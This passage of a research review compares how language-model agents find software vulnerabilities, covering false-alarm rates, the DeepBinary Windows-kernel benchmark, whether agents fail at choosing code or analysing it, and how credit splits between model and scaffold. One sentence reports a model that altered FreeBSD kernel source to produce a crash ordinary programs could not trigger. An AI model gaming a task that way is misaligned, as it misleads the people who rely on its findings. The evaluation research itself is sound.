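In the last column, the ranked search uses some of the reading it saves to make four passes instead of one. Simecek and colleagues found that a single pass recovered on average 68% of what four passes found, so four passes would raise the assumed recall from 30% to about 44%. The ranked search would then find slightly more than the full scan with 40% as much reading. The false-alarm figure is for the worst case, in which no false alarm appears in more than one pass.

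The example probably overstates the benefit of ranking, because the highest-ranked files tend to contain code that looks dangerous. If the scanner flagged 6% of the files without vulnerabilities in the top tenth, one pass would produce 50 false alarms per real find instead of 17. That is still less than half the figure for the full scan.

### False reports on real projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* measured how often such reports are false. The researchers ran five specialised detectors, which combine a language model with fixed program-analysis steps, on up to 24 current open-source projects or parts of projects. They also ran two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and four static bug finders. The false discovery rate is the share of a tool's warnings that are wrong. In the table, the specialised detectors and Codex use GPT-5.4, and Claude Code uses Claude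 Sonnet 4.6.

| Tool | C/C++ warnings per project | C/C++ false | Java warnings per project | Java false | Model cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.4 | 9% | 1.5 | 32% | $5 |
| Claude Code | 6.0 | 74% | 5.1 | 82% | $10 |
| RepoAudit | 50 | 95% | – | – | $85 |
| KNighter | 30 | 96% | – | – | $2 |
| IRIS | – | – | 22 | 79% | $2 |
| LLMDFA | – | – | 1.7 | 100% | $58 |
| INFERROI | – | – | 356 | 96% | $13 |
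| CodeQL (static bug finder) | 753 | 86% | 6.7 | 77% | – |

Codex is an exception. Of its 44 warnings, 35 were real, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. Claude Code cost less per warning ($1.77 against $2.93), but Codex cost less per real finding (about $3.70 against $8.30). Codex also ran more commands per warning (about 32 against 21), which suggests that it checked possible vulnerabilities more thoroughly.

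The researchers used Codex to judge the warnings, including its own, which may have biased the results. They rechecked a sample of 621 judgements by hand and found 94% correct. The sample included up to five real and five false warnings per tool and project, and Codex raised so few warnings that all of them should have been included.

Processing more code didn't produce better results. RepoAudit, which traces paths through the code from many starting points, processed about ten times as much text per project as Codex with the same model. On a separate set of 110 known C and C++ vulnerabilities, RepoAudit found 2 and Codex found 66. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because RepoAudit follows a rigid procedure and had only a limited list of relevant functions.

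The researchers classified the causes of 5,896 false warnings from all the tools. In 63%, the tool treated harmless code as dangerous. In another 15%, it didn't follow the code far enough into other functions or files, and in 9% it overlooked something that made the code safe, such as a check. IRIS with the older GPT-4 produced nearly a third of these warnings, so the percentages partly reflect the faults of one tool.

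Missing context caused one of Claude Code's false alarms. Claude Code correctly reported that a Linux function could return without releasing some memory, but the function that called it released the memory afterwards. A reviewer would have to follow the calls to see that nothing was wrong.

This makes checking slow. The researchers spent more than 150 person-hours on 355 warnings, or about 25 minutes each, including working out why the false ones were wrong. At that rate, the 706 reports from the full scan in the example would take about 300 hours to check, and the 74 from one pass over the top tenth about 31 hours. Model fees would be a minor part of the cost in either case.

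False alarms sometimes share a cause, though. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings of one kind on the media project gpac, and 4,827 of them arose because its analysis didn't account for the fact that certain functions never return an empty result. A reviewer who knew that could dismiss thousands of them at once.

Running a free model locally doesn't avoid the problem. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested older small models this way and reported many false positives and "disastrously low accuracy". Each file took about a minute per call. At that speed, one machine processing one file at a time would need about 24 days to make a single call on each of FreeBSD's 35,000 files.

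### When exhaustive reading can work

Scanning every file makes most sense when a machine can confirm the findings cheaply. *Revelio* (2026) describes a system that confirms suspected memory errors by running the program. It found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities in heavily fuzzed projects for $300, about $16 each. In a comparison with coding agents, it had no false positives. A hundred false alarms for each real vulnerability may be acceptable if checking each one costs only a few cents of computing.

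Even this kind of confirmation needs supervision. Praetorian, a security company that used models to search FreeBSD's kernel, describes a model that changed the kernel's source code to trigger a memory error that ordinary programs couldn't trigger. Carlini's backlog also consisted of crashes, so a person still has to check what a crash means. Other flaws may not cause a crash. If a program lets the wrong user change a setting, for example, a reviewer has to know who was supposed to have permission.

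Using several cheap models also helps. In HoF-Bench, twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 vulnerabilities for $66, while four passes by the best single model found 65 for $128. Cheap passes can therefore make up for some weakness in analysis, but this comparison doesn't measure how many false alarms a full scan would produce.

Scanning files separately works best when everything needed to recognise the flaw is in one file, as with the FreeBSD overflow. In HoF-Bench, 31 of the 95 vulnerabilities involved more than one file. Information from elsewhere in a project can help reveal a flaw even when the mistake is in one place. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tested this on 50 memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. When the researchers gave the agents a list of the functions each project used to reserve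 and release memory, Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%.

Scanning every combination of files would be far too expensive. FreeBSD's 35,000 files form about 612 million pairs, and reading each pair once would cost around $525,000 even at GPT-5.4 nano's price. Anyone searching for flaws that span files therefore has to choose which files to read together, for instance by tracing function calls.

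## Do models miss code they never read, or code they have read?

Agents scored low at naming files on VLoc Bench, but the scores don't show whether the agents never opened the vulnerable code or read it and missed the flaw. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the agent read. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded what seven models read while searching parts of Windows for unknown flaws. They call the benchmark DeepBinary.

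### How DeepBinary works

Each agent received one of twelve compiled parts of the Windows kernel and an instruction to find every valid, unique crash. It had no source code and no hint about where the flaws were or what kind to expect. Some targets process files and disk images, some handle requests from ordinary programs, and others handle network traffic. The targets contain between 1,097 and 34,984 functions each, and 90,705 in total.

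The agents read the code through Ghidra, a program that translates machine code back into something close to source code. Kim and colleagues counted a function as read if they could match Ghidra's output to that function. The agents could also run programs on a Windows virtual machine (a simulated computer), attach altered disk images to it, and inspect its kernel with a debugger. They had no internet access.

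Each search, or campaign, continued until the model had produced three million output tokens, including its reasoning. The main experiment consisted of 84 campaigns, one for each model on each target, and cost about $26,000.

To report a flaw, an agent had to supply a program that used it to crash Windows. Kim and colleagues reran each program four times on fresh machines and used GPT-6 Sol to judge whether the agent's explanation matched the crash. Two reports counted as the same bug if one minimal fix would resolve both. Of the 334 reports, 248 described bugs that the same model had not already reported, 28 were duplicates and 58 failed.

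GPT-6 Sol was both the judge and the model that found the most bugs, but this probably made little difference. When Claude Opus 5 judged test reports with known answers, it disagreed with GPT-6 Sol's overall verdict only once, and human reviewers corrected only 10 verdicts in the main experiment.

### Most models read most of the flawed functions

The 248 bugs trace back to 154 functions. Depending on the model, the agents read an average of 9% to 27% of the functions in a target, but 47% to 89% of the 154 flawed ones. Choosing functions at random within each target would not have produced a gap that large.

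Part of the gap arises because a model normally reads a function before reporting a flaw in it. Kim and colleagues therefore looked separately at the flawed functions that each model never reported. The models had still read 40% to 71% of these, 3.0 to 6.9 times their rate for all functions, after adjusting for how the flaws were spread across targets.

That may reflect good triage, but it could also result from how the 154 functions were selected. A function is among them only if at least one model found a flaw in it. Suppose every model read the same fifth of the code, chosen without skill, and found some of the flaws there. Every known flaw would be in that fifth, so each model would have read 100% of the known flawed functions, five times its overall rate.

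The models seem to have read many of the same functions. Three of the targets interpret the contents of disk images, and they contain 105 of the 154 flawed functions. Of the functions that at least one model read, 33 in every 1,000 were flawed in those three targets, and 3.2 in every 1,000 in the other nine. These rates imply that the seven models together read about 18,500 functions, or a fifth of the total. A function that one model chose to read, flawed or not, was therefore probably much more likely than average to be read by the others. This could account for a large part of the 3.0 to 6.9.

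The models clearly tend to choose the same code to read, and that code contains many bugs. But DeepBinary doesn't compare their choices with a simple ranking, such as longest functions first, so it doesn't show how much skill the choices took.

### Reading the flawed function was often not enough

The evidence about analysis is better, because the logs show which flawed functions a model read without reporting anything. Kim and colleagues give both counts for three models.

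| Model | Flawed functions read | Flawed functions reported | Reported, as a share of read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90 | 52 | 58% |
| GLM 5.3 | 113 | 13 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73 | 4 | 5% |

GLM 5.3 read 23 more of the flawed functions than Opus 5 did, but reported only a quarter as many. If Opus 5 had read as many as GLM 5.3 and still reported 58% of them, it would have reported about 65. If GLM 5.3 had read only as many as Opus 5 and reported them at its own rate, it would have reported about 10. So choosing what to read can't explain why Opus 5 did better. In terms of the first section's formula, GLM 5.3 was more likely to examine a flawed function but much less likely to recognise and confirm the flaw.

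This calculation assumes that a model can read more functions without reading each one less carefully. GLM 5.3 may have skimmed, in which case reading fewer functions might have helped it.

Kim and colleagues also compared the models on bugs that were still unfixed. They reran the crash programs on the September 2026 version of Windows, nine months newer than the one the agents had searched, and 110 of the 248 findings still caused a crash. For 77 of these (70%), at least one other model had read the same function by the same point in its own token budget but never reported a unique bug there. In one case, all six other models had read the function within their first 58,000 output tokens, but only GLM 5.3 reported the flaw, after about 600,000.

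Each finding had six other models that could miss it, so the 70% isn't a failure rate. Some of the misses may not be real, because a model that found the same flaw but attributed it to a different function would count as having missed it. The evidence for a flaw may also be spread over several functions, as in many of the C vulnerabilities in HoF-Bench, so a model that had read the flawed function might not have read all the code it needed.

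Luck probably matters too. The 110 findings represent 70 distinct defects, and only 16 of those were found by more than one model. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol many more times with various tools. It found 76 unfixed defects that none of the seven models had found in the main experiment, and 58 of them appeared in only one run. A model might therefore find many of the flaws it read and missed if it tried again.

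Across the 84 campaigns, the number of functions an agent read had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found (−0.04). This fits the idea that the weaker models did not need to read more code. But the figure combines targets that differ greatly in size and number of bugs. An agent can read thousands of functions in a huge target with few easy bugs and find few bugs, which lowers the correlation even if reading more helps within any one target.

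### Experiments, crashes and bugs

Kim and colleagues broke each model's total into three factors:

unique bugs = experiments × (crashes / experiments) × (unique bugs / crashes)

An experiment here means running one command on the Windows machine or attaching one altered disk image. The equation is true by definition, so it shows where the models differed but not why one beat another. The Opus 5 figures below are estimates from the ratios that Kim and colleagues published.

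| Model | Experiments | Crashes per 100 experiments | Unique bugs per 100 crashes | Unique bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 13,283 | 3.2 | 27 | 116 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5,500 | 3.2 | about 32 | 56 |
| Grok 4.7 | about 1,400 | 4.0 | 45 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | about 12,600 | 0.6 | 17 | 13 |

GLM 5.3 ran nearly as many experiments as GPT-6 Sol, but its experiments crashed Windows less than a fifth as often. It probably analysed the code incorrectly, either testing flaws that weren't there or building inputs that never reached the real ones.

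GPT-6 Sol's lead over Opus 5, by contrast, came from running 2.4 times as many experiments for the same number of tokens. It used about 2,700 output tokens per experiment, compared with 6,500 for Opus 5. Their crash rates were the same, and Opus 5 found slightly more bugs per crash.

Grok 4.7 had the best rates in the table but ran very few experiments. About 65% of its tool calls examined code without running it, and only 7% used the Windows machine or the debugger. Its rates in the table might have been worse if it had experimented as often as GPT-6 Sol, because it may have tested only its most promising ideas.

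Kimi K3 fell behind later in the process. It caused 129 crashes, more than twice Grok 4.7's 55, but found only 15 unique bugs to Grok 4.7's 25. It typically produced 931,000 output tokens between first reading a flawed function and reporting the flaw, compared with 127,000 to 228,000 for the four models that found the most bugs. Ten of its 16 failed reports contained a program that took too long to build, a problem that has little to do with understanding code.

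So choosing code and analysing it don't fully explain how many bugs a model finds. Two models could be equally good at both, and one could still find twice as many bugs because it tests more ideas for the same number of tokens. In the first section's formula, testing more ideas mostly raises the chance of confirming a flaw. It can also raise the chance of recognising one, because an unexpected crash may reveal a flaw that the model hadn't noticed while reading.

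The crash rate doesn't measure only analysis either. GPT-6 Sol caused 7.4 crashes per 100 experiments in the three disk-image targets, compared with 0.8 in the other nine. A model that runs more of its experiments on fragile code will have a higher crash rate, which partly reflects how well it chooses where to look. Agents may also trigger the same bug repeatedly while they work out its cause, so a low number of bugs per crash doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to understand the crashes.

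The models also differed in how long they kept finding bugs. GPT-6 Sol found 51 bugs in its first million output tokens per campaign, 22 in the second and 43 in the third. Grok 4.7 found 18, then 6, then 1, although it submitted 12 reports in both the second and third million. It may have run out of promising places to look, or been unable to find the harder flaws in the places it had already chosen.

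### Making the code easier to read

In the separate GPT-6 Sol experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its tools. This comes closer to a controlled test of analysis, because some tools present the same code more clearly than others. Each run covered all twelve targets, with a budget of two million output tokens per target. They did three runs each with Ghidra and its commercial rivals, IDA Pro and Binary Ninja, and one run in each of the last two conditions.

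| Tools | Functions read per target | Crashes per 100 experiments | Unique bugs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 812 | 2.7 | 70 |
| IDA Pro | 796 | 3.1 | 85 |
| Binary Ninja | 1,079 | 2.9 | 87 |
| Ghidra, no symbols | 629 | 1.4 | 44 |
| No code-reading tool | – | 1.0 | 23 |

GPT-6 Sol read slightly fewer functions with IDA Pro than with Ghidra but found about a fifth more bugs. IDA Pro's output is easier to follow in at least one respect. Where code used a field of a data structure, IDA Pro named the field in 14% of cases and Ghidra in 2%. GPT-6 Sol may therefore have found the extra bugs by understanding the code better rather than by reading more of it. However, the increase is within the margin of error, and two targets account for about two-thirds of it.

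Symbols are the names that programmers gave to functions and data. Without them, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer bugs, with the losses concentrated in the targets that handle files and disks. On those targets it ran more experiments than it did with symbols (1,362 per target, up from 938), but crashes per 100 experiments fell from 4.0 to 1.5. A model can use a name such as "parse header" to judge whether a function is worth opening and to understand what its code is meant to do. Removing the names therefore makes it harder both to choose where to look and to analyse the code, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

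### Flaws that no model found

The 154 flawed functions leave out every flaw that all seven models missed. Microsoft's later updates reveal some of these. Between January and September 2026, Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities in the version the agents had searched. The models had found 58 of them (25%), and even this count is too high, because it includes fixes that blocked a model's crash program without repairing the flaw the model had reported.

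Kim and colleagues don't report whether any model had read the functions behind the other 170. That figure would be a much better test of triage, because Microsoft's list doesn't depend on what these models read. If the models had read most of those functions, analysis would be the main problem in DeepBinary as a whole. If they had read few, the 154 functions make their triage look far better than it was.

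Triage may well matter more in the largest targets. Microsoft fixed 48 vulnerabilities each in ntfs.sys, which handles Windows's standard file system, and win32k, which handles windows and graphics. The seven models reported 51 unique bugs in ntfs.sys, counting a bug once for each model that found it, but only 6 in win32k. In the tools experiment, GPT-6 Sol with Ghidra read an average of 812 functions per target. That would be 18% of the functions in ntfs.sys but only 3% of the 24,142 in win32k. Poor choices about what to read could therefore explain many of the misses in win32k, though its flaws may also be harder to recognise or trigger.

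The logs can overstate or understate what the agents read. A function counts as read once its code appears in a tool's output, even if the model ignored it. Twelve of the 84 campaigns have incomplete records, so the agents in those campaigns read more than the logs show.

With only one campaign per model and target, small differences between models mean little. GPT-6 Sol's totals varied by at most 21% of their average when Kim and colleagues repeated its runs with the same tools. Variation of that size couldn't explain why GPT-6 Sol found 116 bugs and GLM 5.3 found 13, but it could easily explain why Kimi K3 found two more bugs than GLM 5.3.

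Memorisation is a smaller concern because, going by the dates, at most 27 of the 248 findings (11%) could have come from a public fix in the model's training data.

Kim and colleagues say several frontier laboratories have adopted DeepBinary to evaluate their newest models, citing OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as an example. A higher total for a newer model would show progress at finding bugs, but researchers would also need logs of which code the model read to tell whether the progress came from triage or analysis.

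### Evidence from source code

Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, studied 200 runs by four agents on ten CyberGym tasks. The agents had the source code and an entry point but no description of the flaw. Lu and Chen labelled each of the 32,924 steps by purpose, then identified what had gone wrong in the 67 failed runs. If a run had several problems, they assigned each an equal share of the blame.

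| Activity | Share of tokens | Share of blame for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Locating and understanding code | 43% | 28% |
| Reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it | 17% | 40% |

The agents used more of their budget on navigating the code than on analysing it, but they failed more often at analysis. This agrees with DeepBinary, although the agents were given an entry point, so part of the choice of where to look was already made for them.

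The categories are also less distinct than the table suggests. Opening a file to learn how a program works looks the same in a log as opening it to test a suspicion. When Lu and Chen used a model to check their first set of labels, about 3,000 steps moved from locating code to reasoning about flaws. As a result, the share of tokens spent locating code fell from 56% to 43%, and the share spent reasoning rose from 5% to 17%. People who later checked a sample agreed with the revised labels at least 94% of the time, but only one person judged what caused the failures.

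Lu and Chen also gave the agents CodeGraph, a tool that maps which functions call which. CodeGraph should have helped if navigation had been the main obstacle, but the success rate didn't rise for any of the four agents and fell for three, in one case from 50% to 20%. Each agent attempted each task only once with the tool, so the falls may be partly due to chance. The tool also sometimes returned code that had little to do with the flaw.

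Of the 67 failed runs, 38 showed no sign that the agent had ever tested an input. Like Grok 4.7's small number of experiments, this is a failure to try things out, whatever code the agent had read.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* points more to agents looking in the wrong places as the reason they miss flaws. Of the 110 known C and C++ flaws in that study, Codex missed 44 and Claude Code missed 45. The researchers found that in 40 of each agent's misses, the agent either didn't recognise the role of an important function, such as one that reserves memory, or recognised it but didn't examine the relevant places where the program used it.

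Failing to examine those places is a failure of triage, but not recognising the function is harder to classify. An agent that doesn't know a function matters will not search for the code that uses it. In one example, a Linux function reserved memory and sometimes returned without releasing it. Both agents inspected the correct file, which was over 17,000 lines long, and searched it for functions that might reserve memory, but neither found the relevant one, which was specific to Linux.

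A log of opened files would show that both agents opened the right file, but it is possible that neither read the vulnerable function. This may be why the study's findings seem to conflict with those of DeepBinary, which recorded reading function by function. The study's models were also older and may have been worse at choosing what to read.

A complete log of the functions an agent read doesn't show why it opened each one. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes a viewer that links what an agent reads to its messages and later actions. In one run on a program containing planted decoy code, 10 of the agent's 30 tool calls concerned the decoy. The agent read a decoy function and the function it called, then inspected the second function's validation code, which was a real part of the program. This is only one run, but it shows how a decoy can lead an agent to real code.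 If that code had contained a flaw, a reading log would have made the agent's choice look like good triage.

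## How should an evaluation divide the credit?

A reading log shows what an agent looked at. To learn how much those choices mattered, an experimenter has to change part of the system and count the bugs again. Researchers do this in several ways, and the same ranker can get very different amounts of credit depending on the method.

### What each design can show

One way to divide the credit is an ablation, which removes a component to see how much worse the system gets. In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) describe a system made of two models. A strong "Planner" assesses whether a function is vulnerable and requests more code, and a small "Explorer" searches the project and returns what it finds. They tested the system on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their fixed versions, and scored the share of pairs in which it judged both versions correctly. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the Planner, the full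 system scored 42%. DeepSeek alone scored 24% when it did its own searching and 26% when it was given the whole file instead.

An ablation measures what a component adds when everything else is already in place, but it can change more than the experimenter intends. Removing the Explorer took away both the division of labour and a second model, and Sun and Meng acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. All versions of the system also started from the right function, so the experiment doesn't measure how well any of them would have chosen one.

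Another design supplies the correct location, which removes the need to choose, although real hints usually give away part of the analysis as well.

A third approach keeps the scaffold fixed and changes the model. Sun and Meng did this too, using the same Explorer with three different Planners.

| Planner | Function only, no searching | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 26% | 34% |
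| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 30% |

DeepSeek came last without the scaffold and first with it. With 100 pairs, the gaps in the first column could easily be chance, but DeepSeek's gain of 23 points is more than twice that of either other model. A ranking of models in one scaffold may therefore not hold in another.

The most informative design tests every combination of components, in this case every ranker with every analyser. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for agents with separate parts for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small model, Llama3-8b-instruct, in all four roles, then put a test model into every combination of roles, which makes 2⁴ = 16 versions of the agent. Their tasks included shopping, booking flights and mathematics, but not vulnerability discovery.

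Nobody seems to have published a vulnerability study that pairs every ranker with every analyser. Armillotta and colleagues studied part of the analysis side by running the same models with and without context from the rest of the project, which separates the contribution of that context from the model's own.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter pairs each of two rankers with each of two analysers, using the same code and the same budget each time. The bug counts are invented.

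| | Weak analyser | Strong analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ranker | 4 | 8 |
| Strong ranker | 10 | 30 |

The two improvements together add 26 bugs. If the experimenter upgrades the ranker first, the ranker is credited with 6 bugs (from 4 to 10) and the analyser with the other 20. If the experimenter upgrades the analyser first, the analyser is credited with 4 and the ranker with 22. Both calculations are correct, but each makes the second upgrade look more important.

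Ablation doesn't settle how to divide the credit. Removing the strong ranker from the full system means it finds 22 fewer bugs, and removing the strong analyser means it finds 20 fewer. These losses add up to 42, but the two upgrades together gained only 26 bugs.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a component's contribution over every order in which it could join:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

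Here *n* is the number of components, *S* is any set of components that doesn't include *i*, and *v* is the number of bugs found with that set upgraded. With two components there are only two orders, so

ranking = ½ × (10 − 4) + ½ × (30 − 8) = 14

analysis = ½ × (8 − 4) + ½ × (30 − 10) = 12

The shares add up to 26, which is the main attraction of the method. However, each extra component doubles the number of versions to test. For an agent with a planner, tools and a memory, *AEL* (2026) describes both Shapley credit and replacing one module at a time, which requires fewer versions. Its main configuration uses neither and gives each module a third of the credit.

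### What the average hides

Shapley shares of 14 and 12 suggest that buying only the better ranker would gain about 14 bugs. In the example, it would gain 6. Very different results can produce the same shares:

| How the upgrades combine | Neither | Ranker only | Analyser only | Both | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They reinforce each other | 4 | 10 | 8 | 30 | 14 and 12 |
| They simply add up | 4 | 18 | 16 | 30 | 14 and 12 |
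| They mostly overlap | 4 | 26 | 24 | 30 | 14 and 12 |

In the last case, a team with a weak analyser should probably add the ranker. In the first case, the team would gain little until it had both the ranker and a stronger analyser.

A better ranker and a better analyser should reinforce each other somewhat, because the first section's formula multiplies the chance of examining a flaw by the chance of recognising it. In the example, the weak pair finds 4 bugs. Switching to the strong ranker alone multiplies that by 2.5, and switching to the strong analyser alone doubles it. If those factors held throughout, the strong pair would find 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20 bugs, but it finds 30, so something else must account for the other 10. Perhaps the strong ranker favours difficult code, where only the strong analyser can see the flaws. The Shapley shares don't show this extra gain, so an evaluation should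 publish the counts for all four pairings.

### Can anyone separate the two skills?

A serious objection to dividing the credit is that choosing code depends partly on analysing it. An agent often opens a file because it suspects a flaw in a function it has just read, so an agent that analyses code better will also choose better places to look.

Sun and Meng give a good example from a Python library for managing drafts of records. The vulnerable function checks whether a user may publish, then publishes the draft that the user named. The check ignores which draft that is, and the default rule lets anyone publish, but the function looks safe in isolation. The mistake becomes visible when the function is compared with its neighbours for reading, editing and deleting, which all pass the particular draft to the permission check. An agent would open those functions only if it was already considering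 whether the check was too general.

An experimenter can measure the effect of a change even when the parts depend on each other. Replacing the Planner while keeping the Explorer fixed measures the new Planner's total effect, including that of its better requests for code. To measure its analysis alone, the experimenter could give the new Planner exactly the code that the old one had read. If the new Planner finds the flaw only when it can make its own requests, the gain came from its choice of what to read. This test is imperfect because code that suited one model's reasoning may not suit another's.

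*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to follow one change through successive stages. Its agents received the source code of a C or C++ program and the location of one branch, a point where the program does one thing or another. They had to construct an input that made the program take that branch. In one mode they had no feedback, and in another they could check how close an input had come. The averages below cover seven models on 60 tasks.

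| | No feedback | Feedback | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input reached the right function | 62.6% | 75.2% | 1.20 |
| Took the branch, if it reached the function | 30.8% | 48.4% | 1.57 |
| Succeeded overall | 19.3% | 36.4% | 1.89 |

The first two ratios multiply to give the third. Feedback helped with both stages but more with the second, where agents had to work out what conditions the input must satisfy. "Reaching" a function here means getting the program to run it. The agents already knew where the function was, so the result doesn't measure triage.

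The shares can therefore still be measured, but the objection limits what they mean. In the worked example, 16 (30 − 10 − 8 + 4) of the 26 extra bugs appear only when both upgrades are present. The Shapley value splits these equally between the two skills by convention, so the equal split is not evidence of how the agent works.

### Is it the model or the scaffold?

Most recent studies divide credit between the model and the scaffold, often called a harness. This differs from dividing it between triage and analysis, because a scaffold does much more than choose which file the model reads.

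*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, writes each score as a sum:

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is the effect of the model, and βₕ is the effect of the scaffold. The interaction, γₘₕ, measures how well the model and scaffold suit each other, and ε is the variation between repeated runs.

Shi and colleagues tested five models in two general-purpose scaffolds, Claude Code and Terminus 2. The table gives their success rates with feedback.

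| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% |

The scaffold accounts for 78% of the variation in these ten scores, the model for 17%, and their interaction, which here includes luck, for 5%. In their makers' own scaffolds, Kimi and Qwen scored in between, at 16.7% and 13.3%. The number of tool calls doesn't explain the differences. Kimi-K2.6 typically made 242.5 tool calls per task in Terminus 2 and 68 in its maker's scaffold, where it succeeded more often.

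*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues, and found nearly the opposite split. Most of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate them, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the interaction for 5%. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold.

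These results don't really conflict, because the shares depend on which systems are compared. Bulut's data run from October 2023 to September 2026, a period in which models improved greatly. Shi and colleagues compared models of roughly the same generation in two scaffolds, one of which worked badly for them. Adding a model from 2023 to their test would raise the model's share without changing the scaffolds. So a claim that most of the performance comes from the model, or from the scaffold, means little unless the models and scaffolds are specified.

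*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scaffold often matters more when the tasks are long and the models are about equally capable. On one coding benchmark, six leading models in the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 to a different scaffold raised its score by 9.5 points. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test on scientific problems, changing the scaffold gained 11.0 points and changing the model gained 5.1 or 6.0. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the effects of models spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as those of scaffolds.

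Better models don't necessarily make the scaffold less important. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general research questions, after preregistering a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model tested, had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% in its worst and 84% in its best. The worst scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the 28-point gap.

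Ji and colleagues ran the clearest crossed test for vulnerabilities. The table shows how many of their 31 hardest advisories each combination found.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | MiniSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

DeepSeek was the best model in OpenHands and the worst in Claude Code. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports similar reversals on other benchmarks. In this table, the model accounts for 18% of the variation, the scaffold for 18%, and the interaction between them for 64%. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of that 64% is due to chance, and with counts this small it could be a lot. Technical problems may also explain some of it, because 18 of the 39 failures in which an agent produced no usable finding came from GLM-5.2 in OpenHands.

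The reasoning effort setting also affects the score. GLM-5.1 in Claude Code succeeded on 25.0% of the SWE-Test tasks at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, the figures were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. It attempted each task only once per setting, so the smaller differences are not meaningful and even the larger ones are uncertain. Still, two models run at their default settings may use very different levels of effort.

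### When somebody else's analysis is in the scaffold

A scaffold can also contain analysis that its author did beforehand. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build scaffolds that would help a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The builders had 195 practice questions with answers. GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% without a scaffold, 76% on average with one, and 91% with the best. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold.

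This is weaker evidence than it looks that a scaffold can replace a stronger model, because many of the scaffolds answered some questions with fixed rules. On one of the four question sets, the best scaffolds got everything right this way. Some of the credit for GPT-5.4-mini's score therefore belongs to the model that worked out the rules. But GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68% with scaffolds it built itself, so a good part of the gain didn't need a stronger builder.

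The same applies when a small model finds a vulnerability with an expert's hint, like the one about wraparound in AISLE's OpenBSD test. Unknown flaws are probably much harder to reduce to rules than these story questions, so the gains may not carry over.

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, make the strongest claim for scaffolds in security. They work for SuperIntel, which built two of the models they tested. They had agents attack five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities, without giving the agents access to the source code.

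| Setup | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with a simple instruction | 17 |
| The same, with a browser and security tools | 36 |
| The same tools, with expert testing procedures | 83 |
| Expert procedures, with fixed rules to confirm each finding | 68 |

They conclude that "methodology, not scale, is the primary lever". The procedures clearly helped, raising the number of finds from 36 to 83. But Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 with the same procedures, and it also reported 45 false positives. Changing the model therefore reduced the number of finds by 35, not far short of the 47 the procedures added, though no part of the test varied scale alone.

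The procedures also combine both skills, so the 47 extra finds can't be divided between them. Each agent works through a list of every address where the application accepts requests, which determines where to look, and tests each one for a particular type of flaw, which determines what to look for. The totals should also be read with care, because the abstract gives 4–8% and 10–19% of the vulnerabilities for the first two setups, while the counts in the table come to 14% and 31%.

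### Choosing a baseline for uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

They recommend letting the people without AI use search engines, documentation and their other usual tools, since withholding these would make the AI look better than it is. They also recommend testing the AI alone. If an expert with a model finds 30 bugs and the model alone finds 28, the expert adds very little.

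The choice of baseline can change the result completely. In this invented example, a frontier system finds 30 bugs, and each baseline has the same time and money.

| Baseline | Bugs found | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reading code without tools | 3 | 10 |
| Expert with fuzzers and static bug finders | 10 | 3 |
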